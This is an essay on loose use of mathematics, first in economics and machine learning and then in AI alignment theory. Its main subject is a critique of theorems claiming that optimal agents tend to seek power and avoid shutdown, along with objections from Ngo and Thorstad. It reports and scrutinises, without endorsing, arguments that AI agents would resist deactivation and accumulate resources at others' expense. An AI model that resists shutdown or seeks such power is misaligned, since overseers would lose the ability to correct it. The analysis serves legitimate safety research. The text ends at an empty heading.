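# Mathiness and decorative formalism in theoretical AI alignment papers

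## What mathiness is and what a theorem can support

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of its papers report experiments, while in theoretical ones researchers define notions such as agency or deception in symbols, prove theorems about them, and use the theorems to support claims about AI systems that exist now or may exist soon. The theorems usually concern simplified objects, such as an agent that always picks the best available action, but the systems people worry about are neural networks produced by a long and messy training process. A reader who has checked every line of a proof may therefore still not know how much to believe about the networks.

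Mathiness is the mixing of words and symbols so loosely that a formal result appears to support an informal claim it does not support. The term comes from a dispute in economics. *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) uses it for a style that mixes words and symbols as good theory does, but leaves room for slippage between a verbal statement and the symbols that supposedly express it, and between theoretical and empirical statements.

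### Romer's complaint about growth theory

Romer uses Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth as his example of mathematical theory done properly. Solow tied the word "capital" to a variable in his equations, and tied the variable to national income data and to machines and buildings that anyone could see. By contrast, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott introduced a new input to production in a 2010 paper and called it "location". The word already had precise meanings in other economic theories, but none of them carried over because the equations were completely different. The quantity of location has no unit and corresponds to nothing observable, yet McGrattan and Prescott asserted without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra 5-year-old, and the equations give no way to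 tell.

His case against Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll (2014) is subtler, because it turns on a limit. Their model yields steady growth at some positive rate g under an assumption that is hard to justify. They offered a more plausible alternative, in which new knowledge arrives at a very low rate β, and called the two "observationally equivalent". For any β above zero, the alternative economy does eventually turn into the original one, so its growth rate in the infinitely long run is also g. But the switch takes longer as β shrinks. Fix any date T at which someone might measure growth, let β go to zero, and the growth measured at that date goes to zero as well:

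- let T go to infinity first, then β to zero: growth is g
- let β go to zero first, then T to infinity: growth is 0

Both calculations are right, but the term "observationally equivalent" is wrong because every observation happens at a particular date. A theorem about a learner with unlimited data may likewise fail to describe a learner with a finite amount.

Romer feared that mathematical theory would become what economists call a "market for lemons". In such a market, such as the one for used cars, buyers cannot tell good from bad, so they pay only an average price and sellers of good cars leave. Readers, he argues, have trouble telling mathiness from mathematical theory, and checking takes work. A few bad articles make readers discount mathematical papers only slightly. After enough wasted effort, readers stop taking any paper with symbols seriously, and authors stop doing the hard work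 that nobody rewards, leaving only mathiness.

Romer's evidence that economics had already reached this point is thin. It consists of a handful of papers, including one with a flawed proof that colleagues and referees missed. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a think tank's round-up of the debate, records the economist Joshua Gans's reply that anecdotes do not show a pervasive problem and that someone should test the claim. It also reports a useful distinction Dietz Vollrath draws between mathiness and "decorative math", extra machinery that changes none of a paper's conclusions. Vollrath finds decorative math frustrating but says Romer meant the disconnect between the language and the mathematics.

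Mathiness and decorative formalism both occur in alignment papers, but they are different faults. Decorative formalism consists of equations or theorems that an author could delete without changing any of the paper's claims or predictions. Mathematics is load-bearing if removing or altering it would change what the paper is entitled to claim or predict. Decorative formalism can be harmless if nobody bases a conclusion on it, while a short, relevant theorem can still be mathy if the prose around it claims too much.

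### Mathiness in machine learning

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) applied the term "mathiness" to machine learning three years after Romer used it. The paper describes three forms that mathiness takes.

Spurious theorems lend authority to empirical results without supporting the paper's main claims. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had limited relevance to the learning algorithm he was proposing but might have given readers a sense of depth.

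Other claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. A paper on why neural networks are hard to train cited work in statistical physics to claim that, in high dimensions, all local minima of a certain kind of random function probably have an error close to the lowest possible. This looks like a theorem, but without an exact statement readers can't tell whether the gap between those errors and the lowest possible error vanishes as the dimension grows or is just small in typical settings. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect it is partly the second.

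Authors also cite real theorems whose relevance is doubtful. Many use the "no free lunch" theorem to justify methods without guarantees, although the theorem does not rule out methods with guarantees.

Suggestive definitions are a related fault, which Lipton and Steinhardt classify as misuse of language rather than mathiness. An author gives a technical quantity an everyday name, which implies everyday connotations without any argument for them. "Curiosity" and "fear" have both been used to name training techniques (Lipton himself coined the second). In fairness research, terms from complex legal doctrine now label simple statistical equations. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to an equation in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, that contains the terms "intelligence" and "optimization power". The equation assumes that each is a single number, which is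 a substantive claim that needs an argument. This may be the most important item on their list for alignment theory, because so many of its definitions attach words like "power" or "deception" to a formula.

Their best-known example is Adam, an optimizer, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The paper that introduced Adam, by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba (2015), showed that it performed well in practice. The paper also included a theorem that Adam converges when the error function is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl, so any point where the error stops falling is a lowest point. But the paper was mainly about non-convex error functions, such as those of neural networks, which have many hills and separate valleys. Lipton and Steinhardt call the theorem "perhaps unnecessary" in such a paper. Later work showed that the proof was incorrect.

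The two defects are independent. Even if the proof had been sound, the theorem would have covered only convex functions, and the case for using Adam on neural networks would still have rested on the experiments. The proof's failure therefore did not weaken that case. By the definition above, the theorem was decorative with respect to the claim most readers cared about. Lipton and Steinhardt also treat the example as evidence of how ubiquitous the problem is, but one paper cannot show that, so Gans's objection to Romer applies to them too.

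### From assumptions to a claim about a real system

An argument that uses a theorem to say something about the world has four parts:

assumptions → theorem → interpretation → claim about a real system

The argument can fail at each arrow. At the first, the proof may be wrong, so that the theorem does not follow from the assumptions, as happened with Adam's convergence proof. Mathematicians are good at finding such errors and can usually settle whether a proof contains one.

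An author who interprets a theorem translates its symbols into words, and the words may imply more than the symbols did. This happened with "location" and "observationally equivalent". Checking the algebra will not reveal the fault, so a reader has to replace the suggestive word with its definition each time it occurs and see whether the sentence still sounds like a discovery.

The last step is to apply the interpreted result to an actual system, and it usually fails because the system does not satisfy the assumptions. Adam's convergence theorem, for example, assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Bruegel reports that Paul Pfleiderer calls economic models "chameleons" when their assumptions have dubious connections to the real world, yet people apply their conclusions to it without enough criticism.

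A false assumption does not necessarily make an argument's conclusion wrong. Every model contains idealizations, which are assumptions that its author knows are false of the real system but makes so that the model can be analysed. Ignoring air resistance, for example, gives a nearly right answer for how a dropped stone falls but a badly wrong one for a feather. An assumption is critical if replacing it with a more realistic one would change the conclusion. When a critical assumption is false of the real system, the model does not support the conclusion about that system.

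Calling a paper mathy is a judgement about the link between its result and its claim (the second and third arrows), not about its proof. Romer makes this explicit when he discusses a 2009 paper by Lucas. The proof needed a certain ratio to be less than one, but a formula on the same page implied that it was greater than one. Romer writes that anyone who does mathematics makes such slips, and that this one was not a sign of mathiness.

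Calling a paper mathy is not a judgment of its authors' motives, although Romer did use the term to accuse his opponents of academic politics, of using loose mathematics to defend a position they were losing. Lipton and Steinhardt dropped that accusation. They picked examples from their own papers and from researchers they admired, and wrote that finding one of these patterns in a paper does not indict its authors. Their version is better for alignment, partly because motives are hard to establish and partly because a sincere author can make every one of these mistakes. Romer later allowed that authors can use the style to persuade themselves as well as their readers.

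### Whether equations persuade readers

Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, since reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth even when they are hard to decipher. If that is right, authors have a reason to add decorative equations. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, ran an experiment to test a version of this idea.

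In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) used Amazon's Mechanical Turk to recruit 200 American adults who reported having a postgraduate degree, mostly a master's. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on job prospects after prison, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation. He had adapted it from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract. The table shows how many points the sentence added to the ratings.

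| Field of reader's degree | Readers | Average gain from the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall gain is statistically solid but modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. It did seem to vary by field, but Eriksson notes that he did not test whether mathematical training was the reason, and 16 medical readers are too few to tell whether the effect occurs in medicine.

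Eriksson used a gibberish sentence, which a trained reader could dismiss on sight. The experiment did not include a correct theorem that fails to bear on the claim, which is much harder to dismiss, so it does not show that machine-learning researchers are safe from mathiness. The result applies more directly to other readers of alignment papers, such as officials and journalists, many of whom have no mathematical training.

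In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) compared equations per page with citations received by May 2011 for all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. After adjusting for length and journal, they found that each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers. They found no clear change in citations from theoretical papers, which they identified roughly by the word "model" in the title or abstract. Equations in an appendix made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the main text.

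Other scientists objected at once. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reran the analysis and let the effect of equation density differ between journals. This model fitted better, and in *The American Naturalist*, the more theoretical journal, citations rose with equation density. He also noted that papers with more theory have more equations, so biologists may cite them less because they care less about theory, not because of the equations. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, argued that the study mistook correlation for causation, and that citations are a bad measure of understanding because people routinely misread some of the most cited work in biology. Chitnis and Smith (2012) argued that readers should also make an effort to understand the theory.

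Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, then took the question to physics. They plotted citations against equation density for articles from two volumes of *Physical Review Letters* and saw no significant trend. They also noted that the two most cited papers in the biology data were dense with equations. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, answered that plots are no substitute for a statistical test, ran one on the same physics data, and found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, argued that the data were too noisy for any such conclusion. A weak negative correlation probably exists in physics, but its cause is still unknown because nobody in this exchange ruled out Gibbons's confound.

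This is consistent with Eriksson's result. He measured a snap judgement of quality, while citations over a decade reflect whether other researchers found a use for the work. Equations could easily make a paper seem better at first and still reduce its citations.

The evidence for machine learning is correlational. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading conference, and reported that reviewers' scores for contribution rise with the number of equations and tables. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), a study of a language-processing conference, found that accepted papers tend to use more mathematics of a particular kind, but it inferred this from a few hand-picked word sequences. Both findings fit Lipton's anecdote, but they fit equally well with the possibility that better papers contain more mathematics because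 they need it.

*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) suggests that at least some of the mathematics in machine-learning papers helps people who are trying to make the methods work. It relates the content of papers to the time needed to reproduce their results. Papers with no equations took longer to reproduce, and more equations were associated with faster reproduction, up to about five per page. More proofs were also associated with faster reproduction, up to about one for every two pages.

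Peer review is a weak filter for decorative math. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict acceptance from the paper alone. The best model got 68% of ICLR decisions right, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also cites two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions. Roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Publication is therefore little evidence that any reviewer checked whether a paper's theorem supports its claim.

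### The vocabulary of the theorems

Most theorems about AI alignment use concepts from two older theories. Expected utility theory is about choice under uncertainty. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Suppose a gamble gives a 90% chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a 10% chance of one with utility −50. Its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4, so an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed outcome with utility 3.

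Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of choices and with systems that learn from numerical scores. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for moving between states, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A policy is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy does better. The usual measure is expected total reward, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

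A robot in a warehouse makes a small example. It can work at a near bay, which pays 1 point per step from the start, or at a far bay, which pays nothing on the first step and 2 points on every step after that. The discounted totals are

near: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

far: 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2γ/(1 − γ)

The far bay is the better choice whenever γ is greater than ½. This is a small theorem with a complete proof. Someone might interpret it as "patient agents seek larger delayed rewards", which is fair if "patient" means only that γ exceeds ½. They might then claim that a robot controlled by a neural network will go to the far bay.

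That claim is about a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time, in response to the rewards collected so far, and then stops, so the resulting policy may not be optimal. A robot that never tried the far bay during training may well stay at the near one for good, even with γ at 0.99. The claim therefore needs a further premise, that training finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy, which the algebra does not establish. The early power-seeking theorems concern optimal policies in Markov decision processes, so applying them to trained systems requires a similar premise.

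## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would want some of the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012, arguing that some means help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that it combines the claim that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal with the claim that agents will therefore pursue it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an agent may also care about things that the pursuit would damage. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it.

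In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make the thesis precise enough to prove. Turner also had a more technical motive, which he explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He had designed a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. The method also seemed to protect goals that people cared about, even though nobody had told the agent what those were. He wanted to know what about the structure of the world made this work.

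### Options and POWER

The theorems concern Markov decision processes with a finite number of states. An agent that starts in state s and follows policy π has a discounted visit distribution, which is a list with one entry for each state. The entry records how often the agent will be in that state, and later visits count for less:

f(π, s) = e(s₀) + γ·e(s₁) + γ²·e(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the next one, and so on. e(s₁) is a list with a 1 for state s₁ and a 0 for every other state. If the environment is random, the entries are averages. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value.

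The set F(s) contains every visit distribution that some policy can produce from state s. It describes the agent's options at s and does not depend on the reward function, which specifies the agent's goals.

Turner and colleagues then define the POWER of a state, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It measures how well an optimal agent could do from that state on average, across many reward functions:

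POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*, the optimal value, is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s. E is an average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts the present reward R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, which keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

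Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent does not discount the future. In a shutdown state that it can never leave, the agent receives the same reward forever, so POWER is the average value of that reward, 1/2. In a room with two states, where the agent can stay in either or cross to the other, it settles in the one with the higher reward, so POWER is the average of the larger of two rewards, 2/3. In a room with n such states, POWER is n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 for 99 states.

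POWER is a reasonable measure of the ability to achieve goals in general. But it involves only one agent, so a state can have high POWER without anyone else having less. In everyday use, "power" often means power over other people, which the formula doesn't measure.

### What "most reward functions" means

An earlier version of the paper assumed that the rewards of different states were independent draws from the same distribution, as in the example above. Turner admitted in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal guide to that version, that realistic tasks don't satisfy this assumption. The 2021 version replaces it with a count of permutations. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by shuffling its rewards among the states.

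Suppose an agent must choose between the shutdown state and the two-state room, and cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three states.

| Shutdown | Room, state A | Room, state B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room |

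Shutdown is best in two of the six arrangements. If the room has 99 states and all 100 rewards differ, shutdown is best only when it has the highest reward, which happens in 1% of arrangements.

The formal definition of "most" is weaker than these numbers suggest. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy the opposite inequality. Ties count for neither side. For example, a reward function might penalize one state out of 100 and be indifferent among the rest. In 99 of the 100 arrangements, the penalized state is in the room, so shutdown is exactly as good as the best state there and the agent has no reason to avoid it. The agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only in the arrangement that penalizes it. The count is 1 to 0 with 99 ties, which meets the definition's condition for "most" reward functions to favour the room.

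The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, so someone who is unsure what an agent's rewards are can apply it to their beliefs.

### The two theorems and why they hold

Both theorems compare sets of options. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some state labels in pairs turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The two-state room contains a copy of shutdown, because swapping the labels "shutdown" and "A" turns "stay in shutdown forever" into "stay in A forever". Shutdown doesn't contain a copy of the room.

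One theorem is about POWER:

if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1

For most reward functions, a state s with at least as many options as a state s′ has at least as much POWER as s′. If s also has a useful option with no counterpart at s′, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most reward functions.

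The other theorem is about what an optimal agent does. Write F(s, a) for the options that remain when the agent's policy is to take action a in state s:

if F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal) for every γ from 0 to 1

This result also requires that the agent has no other way into the parts of the environment that a and a′ lead to. Otherwise a third action might offer a better route.

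The permutation argument behind both results is short. Write V(s, R) for the optimal value of state s under reward function R, and φR for the reward function after the label swap φ. Suppose s contains a copy of s′, but R happens to favour s′. Then

V(s, φR) ≥ V(s′, R) > V(s, R) ≥ V(s′, φR)

The first step holds because anything the agent could do from s′ has a relabelled counterpart from s, and the rewards are relabelled in the same way. The middle step is the assumption that R favours s′. The last step repeats the first with the swap undone. So whenever R favours s′, φR favours s. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so the ones that favour s′ cannot outnumber the ones that favour s. In the table, swapping shutdown with A pairs the first row with the third and the second with the fourth. The last two rows are left over and both favour the room, so more rows favour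 the room than shutdown.

These theorems hold at every discount rate, but *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes the symmetries they need as "hard-to-satisfy". The results about shutdown therefore come from a version for agents that care only about long-run average reward. This version compares the states or cycles where an agent can end up, not how it gets there. In an example from Turner's guide, a Tic-Tac-Toe player facing a fixed opponent can end the game immediately in five ways or make a move that leads to five other final boards. If rewards are independent draws, each final board has the same chance of being best, so the move that prolongs the game is optimal for 50% of goals and each of the others for 10%.

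A corollary covers shutdown. If an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is one of these states, and the agent can't leave it, so for most reward functions it is optimal never to enter it.

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, where one wrong turn takes the player into a ghost. They represent death as a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the board, and conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately. They are right to limit the conclusion to immediate death. A player who dies later somewhere else ends up in a different final configuration, so the corollary doesn't establish that most reward functions favour surviving.

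The proof of the corollary about shutdown does not use the definition of POWER. The definition is needed only for the further claim that an agent that avoids shutdown is thereby seeking power.

### The one-way street

That further claim can fail. In an online discussion of the result, a critic described an environment like a one-way street. Suppose there are five states in a row, and at each one the agent can stop for good or move to the next. The last state represents shutdown. With independent uniform rewards and a discount factor very close to 1, the agent moves to the best state ahead, or stays where it is if none is better.

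| State | POWER | Share of reward functions for which moving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | none |

Every move forward lowers the agent's POWER, but in each of the first three states, moving forward is optimal for most reward functions. Optimal policies in this environment therefore do not tend to seek POWER.

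Turner replied that the theorem about long-run outcomes still gives the right answer, since stopping before the last state is optimal for four out of five reward functions. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will keep its POWER along the way, because that would require a choice between two separate sets of outcomes. On the street the sets overlap, since every place the agent could stop after moving on was already available to it before it moved. The paper's appendix contains a similar case, in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

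The critic's main complaint was that the paper had no simple description of the environments its main claim applies to. Turner agreed that this needed fixing and suggested, as a rule of thumb, looking for a point where the agent must choose between two non-overlapping sets of long-run outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other.

The mathematics is essential here. The informal argument is that more options are useful for more goals, so most agents will keep their options open. This reasoning gives the wrong answer in the street example, and the theorem's conditions identify where it goes wrong. The theorem improves on the verbal argument, but only for optimal agents in environments of the right kind.

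### What the proofs assume

- The environment has a finite number of states and the agent can observe its current state completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real-world tasks are only partly observable.
- The agent's policy is optimal. They also acknowledge that learned policies rarely are, even superhuman ones, in complex environments.
- Reward depends only on the current state. An agent that cares about how it reached a state fits the model only if the states themselves record the history.
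- Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally. Designers try to choose good reward functions, so some members of an orbit are much more likely to occur than others. Turner and colleagues say so, but add that it may still be hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.
- The environment has the required symmetry. Randomness can easily destroy it. The critic pointed out that if even one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, the player can't be certain of reaching any particular final board, and the corollary no longer applies. Its conclusion might still be true, since the conditions are sufficient and not necessary.
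- Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. If a modeller used four states for shutdown and two for the room, shutdown would be the best choice in four cases out of six. Thorstad builds an objection on a similar change.
- For the results about shutdown, the agent cares only about average reward in the infinitely long run. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but leave it to future work to connect this limit with what is optimal for an agent that discounts the future slightly.

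### From the theorem to a conjecture

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues imagine a real-world intelligent agent whose designers plan to deactivate it if it misbehaves. They write that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They conjecture, "extrapolating" from their results, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment.

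These are two separate steps beyond the theorem. In the model, an agent avoids shutdown by taking a different action. Modeling an agent that resists its designers would require an environment in which they try to shut it down and it can stop them. The corollary would apply only if that environment met the corollary's conditions. The conjecture goes further, because the model represents neither resources nor anyone who might lose them. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge this gap, writing that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. The conjecture may be true, but the evidence for it is the same informal argument people made before the theorems existed.

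The paper's conclusion states, "Our results do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." Turner went much further in May 2023, when he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning". The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in training it is a signal for adjusting a network, which may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular.

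## Whether the power-seeking theorems apply to trained systems

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had already objected to Turner's use of optimal policies in an exchange of online comments. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals, and Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. Suppose an agent is already highly intelligent and can make long-term plans, but has no goals yet. Training it on a random reward function will probably teach it to seek things like survival. But if training starts from a network with random parameters, the network will probably get stuck at some mediocre behaviour that no small adjustment improves, and never learn to represent goals at all. Ngo thought people imagined the first case too often. Developers also choose the rewards during the long period before a network becomes such a planner,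 so they may be able to influence how it thinks about power.

### Optimal policies and learned skill

Ngo then argued that safety researchers shouldn't think about optimal policies at all. An optimal policy for human reproduction would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and a person with it would probably be born knowing a huge amount, so we can't learn anything about how people behave by studying that policy.

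Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He conceded in a footnote that the proofs cover tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses these for serious tasks. But he thought that anyone who expects a design to be dangerous when optimal but safe in practice needs a strong explanation. He also said that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, so it is a sensible place to start.

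Ngo answered that almost none of the interesting convergence results hold for neural networks, and that people pick the algorithm that works over the one with a proof. He also didn't think it was necessary to understand optimal behaviour first. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the video game StarCraft, but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program that plays it, such as that it won't take over the world.

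Turner compared his model to the physicist's spherical cow, and argued that it is better to start with a sphere and then work out which differences from a real cow matter than to forbid spheres. Ngo agreed that some simplified models are useful, but said that others describe a different phenomenon and leave people understanding the real one less well. He said Turner could only model the cow as a sphere by making it infinitely heavy, so the apparent prediction that it would roll downhill was really a prediction that it would swallow the hill. An optimal tabular policy lists the best action for every state. Ngo called this a "cheat sheet", which looks like skill only in very simple cases, and compared it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

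Turner's best argument was that a theory can predict what a capable agent *won't* do. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals are better served outside the shutdown state, a superintelligent agent can see it too. He contrasted this with a bad use of the theory. If some convoluted series of actions would make an agent a god, performing it is optimal for most agents, but real agents might not find it. A way to avoid shutdown may be much easier to find.

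He also proposed replacing the optimal value in his definitions with the reward that a particular training algorithm A actually achieves:

average return of A at s = E[V(s, γ) under the policy that A produces for R]

The average is over reward functions R, as before. The definition now includes training, but calculating the average requires knowing which policies the algorithm produces, and that was the question in dispute.

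The Kasparov argument is a good answer to the complaint that real agents are not optimal, at least when the means is easy to spot. It doesn't address Ngo's other complaint, that instrumental convergence is about what an agent does after training, in pursuit of whatever goals it learned, and those goals may look nothing like reward functions. Ngo suggested that neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. Such agents could score well on almost any reward function without developing a drive to survive. Turner agreed that this was important and limited his claim to cases in which the agent pursues the reward function it was trained on. He still doubted that studying the idealized theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

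He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and he had been "very wrong to disagree". He wrote that not listening was "a serious error and made my work way less impactful". He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". An agent with these has its own ranking of outcomes and uses its own model of the world to search for plans that score well. If a trained network works like that, its internal ranking can take the place of the reward function in the theorems.

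Researchers would then have to show that a network has such a ranking and find out which ones training tends to produce. The answers may depend on the training method. Turner argues that reward is only a training signal. A critic replied that some methods train a system to predict future reward and choose actions accordingly. The critic's example was DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and which the critic considered closer to a reward maximizer. The theorems' picture of an agent is therefore closer to some trained systems than to others.

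### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's objections would apply even if trained agents did have clear goals. He would not rob a bank even if the money would be useful to him, so finding something useful is different from pursuing it. Pursuing something is also different from pursuing it by any means. Most people want to be paid, but few would commit robbery, and almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly, according to Thorstad, because most people find the prospect unappealing. Arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe depend on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

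In Turner's model the reward function covers everything the agent cares about, so an agent with scruples about robbery has low rewards in the states where it has robbed someone. The theorem accounts for scruples by counting this reward function alongside every shuffled version of it, including those that reward robbery. Thorstad's gap then becomes a question of how likely the versions without scruples are, and the theorem can't establish that.

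His next charge is premise shifting, or proving one claim when the argument needs another. The theorems' conclusion about shutdown helps answer someone who says that people could simply switch off an AI that was trying to disempower them. But that answer assumes the AI is trying to disempower them, which is the claim that needed an argument.

Turner's conjecture about resources would supply the missing step if it followed from the theorems, and Thorstad considers two ways it might. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take everything it can. But disempowering humans could also close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues. The second is that agents tend to seek POWER. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that ability in order to help people or save the whales.

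A defender can reply that shutdown avoidance matters even if the agent isn't plotting against humanity. An off switch also protects against ordinary malfunctions, so an agent that disables it is dangerous whatever its goals. This reply is fair, but it supports a more modest conclusion.

Another reply is that Thorstad demands too much. He analyses a version of the argument from the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans. One sufficiently capable system might be enough, so it may not matter what a wide range of agents would do. I find this convincing as a defence of Carlsmith's argument, but it makes the theorems less relevant to it. If a single system could cause a catastrophe, the goals of the systems developers actually build are what matter, and a result about most possible reward functions is poor evidence about those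 goals.

### Dreamland

In his most original objection, Thorstad applies the same theorem to a different environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other, but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose an agent can either settle permanently in any of 100 states in the live world or enter a single shutdown state. It cares only about its long-run average reward, and every state has a different reward. Shutdown is then best in 1 out of every 101 arrangements of the rewards. If a Dreamland of 900 states replaces the shutdown state, the agent has 1,000 places to settle, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 900 out of every 1,000 arrangements.

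| How the model represents being switched off | Share of arrangements that favour it |
|---|---|
| One state | 1/101, about 1% |
| 900 linked states, each with its own reward | 900/1,000, or 90% |
| 900 linked states that always share one reward | 1/101, about 1% |

The theorem is correct in every row, but the first two rows give opposite predictions about whether the agent will abandon the live world. Thorstad says a defender of the theorem faces a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would see that the 900 states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behavior, and the original argument about shutdown also loses its support.

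The best reply is to accept the third row. Two states should count as one if no plausible goal distinguishes between them. No plausible goal depends on which sheep is being counted, so Dreamland's 900 states are a single outcome. But the live world contains cities, forests and factories, and many goals distinguish between those. With this correction, the theorem again favours staying out of Dreamland, by 100 to 1.

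I think this reply rescues the conclusion about shutdown, but it makes the conclusion depend on a substantive assumption about goals. To merge the sheep states, a modeller has to assume something about which differences agents care about, and the theorem was attractive because it appeared to need very little information about goals. The assumption is plausible, and people who made the informal argument already relied on it. Given this assumption, the permutation count adds some precision but little further reason to believe the conclusion.

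### What a shuffled reward function says about an agent

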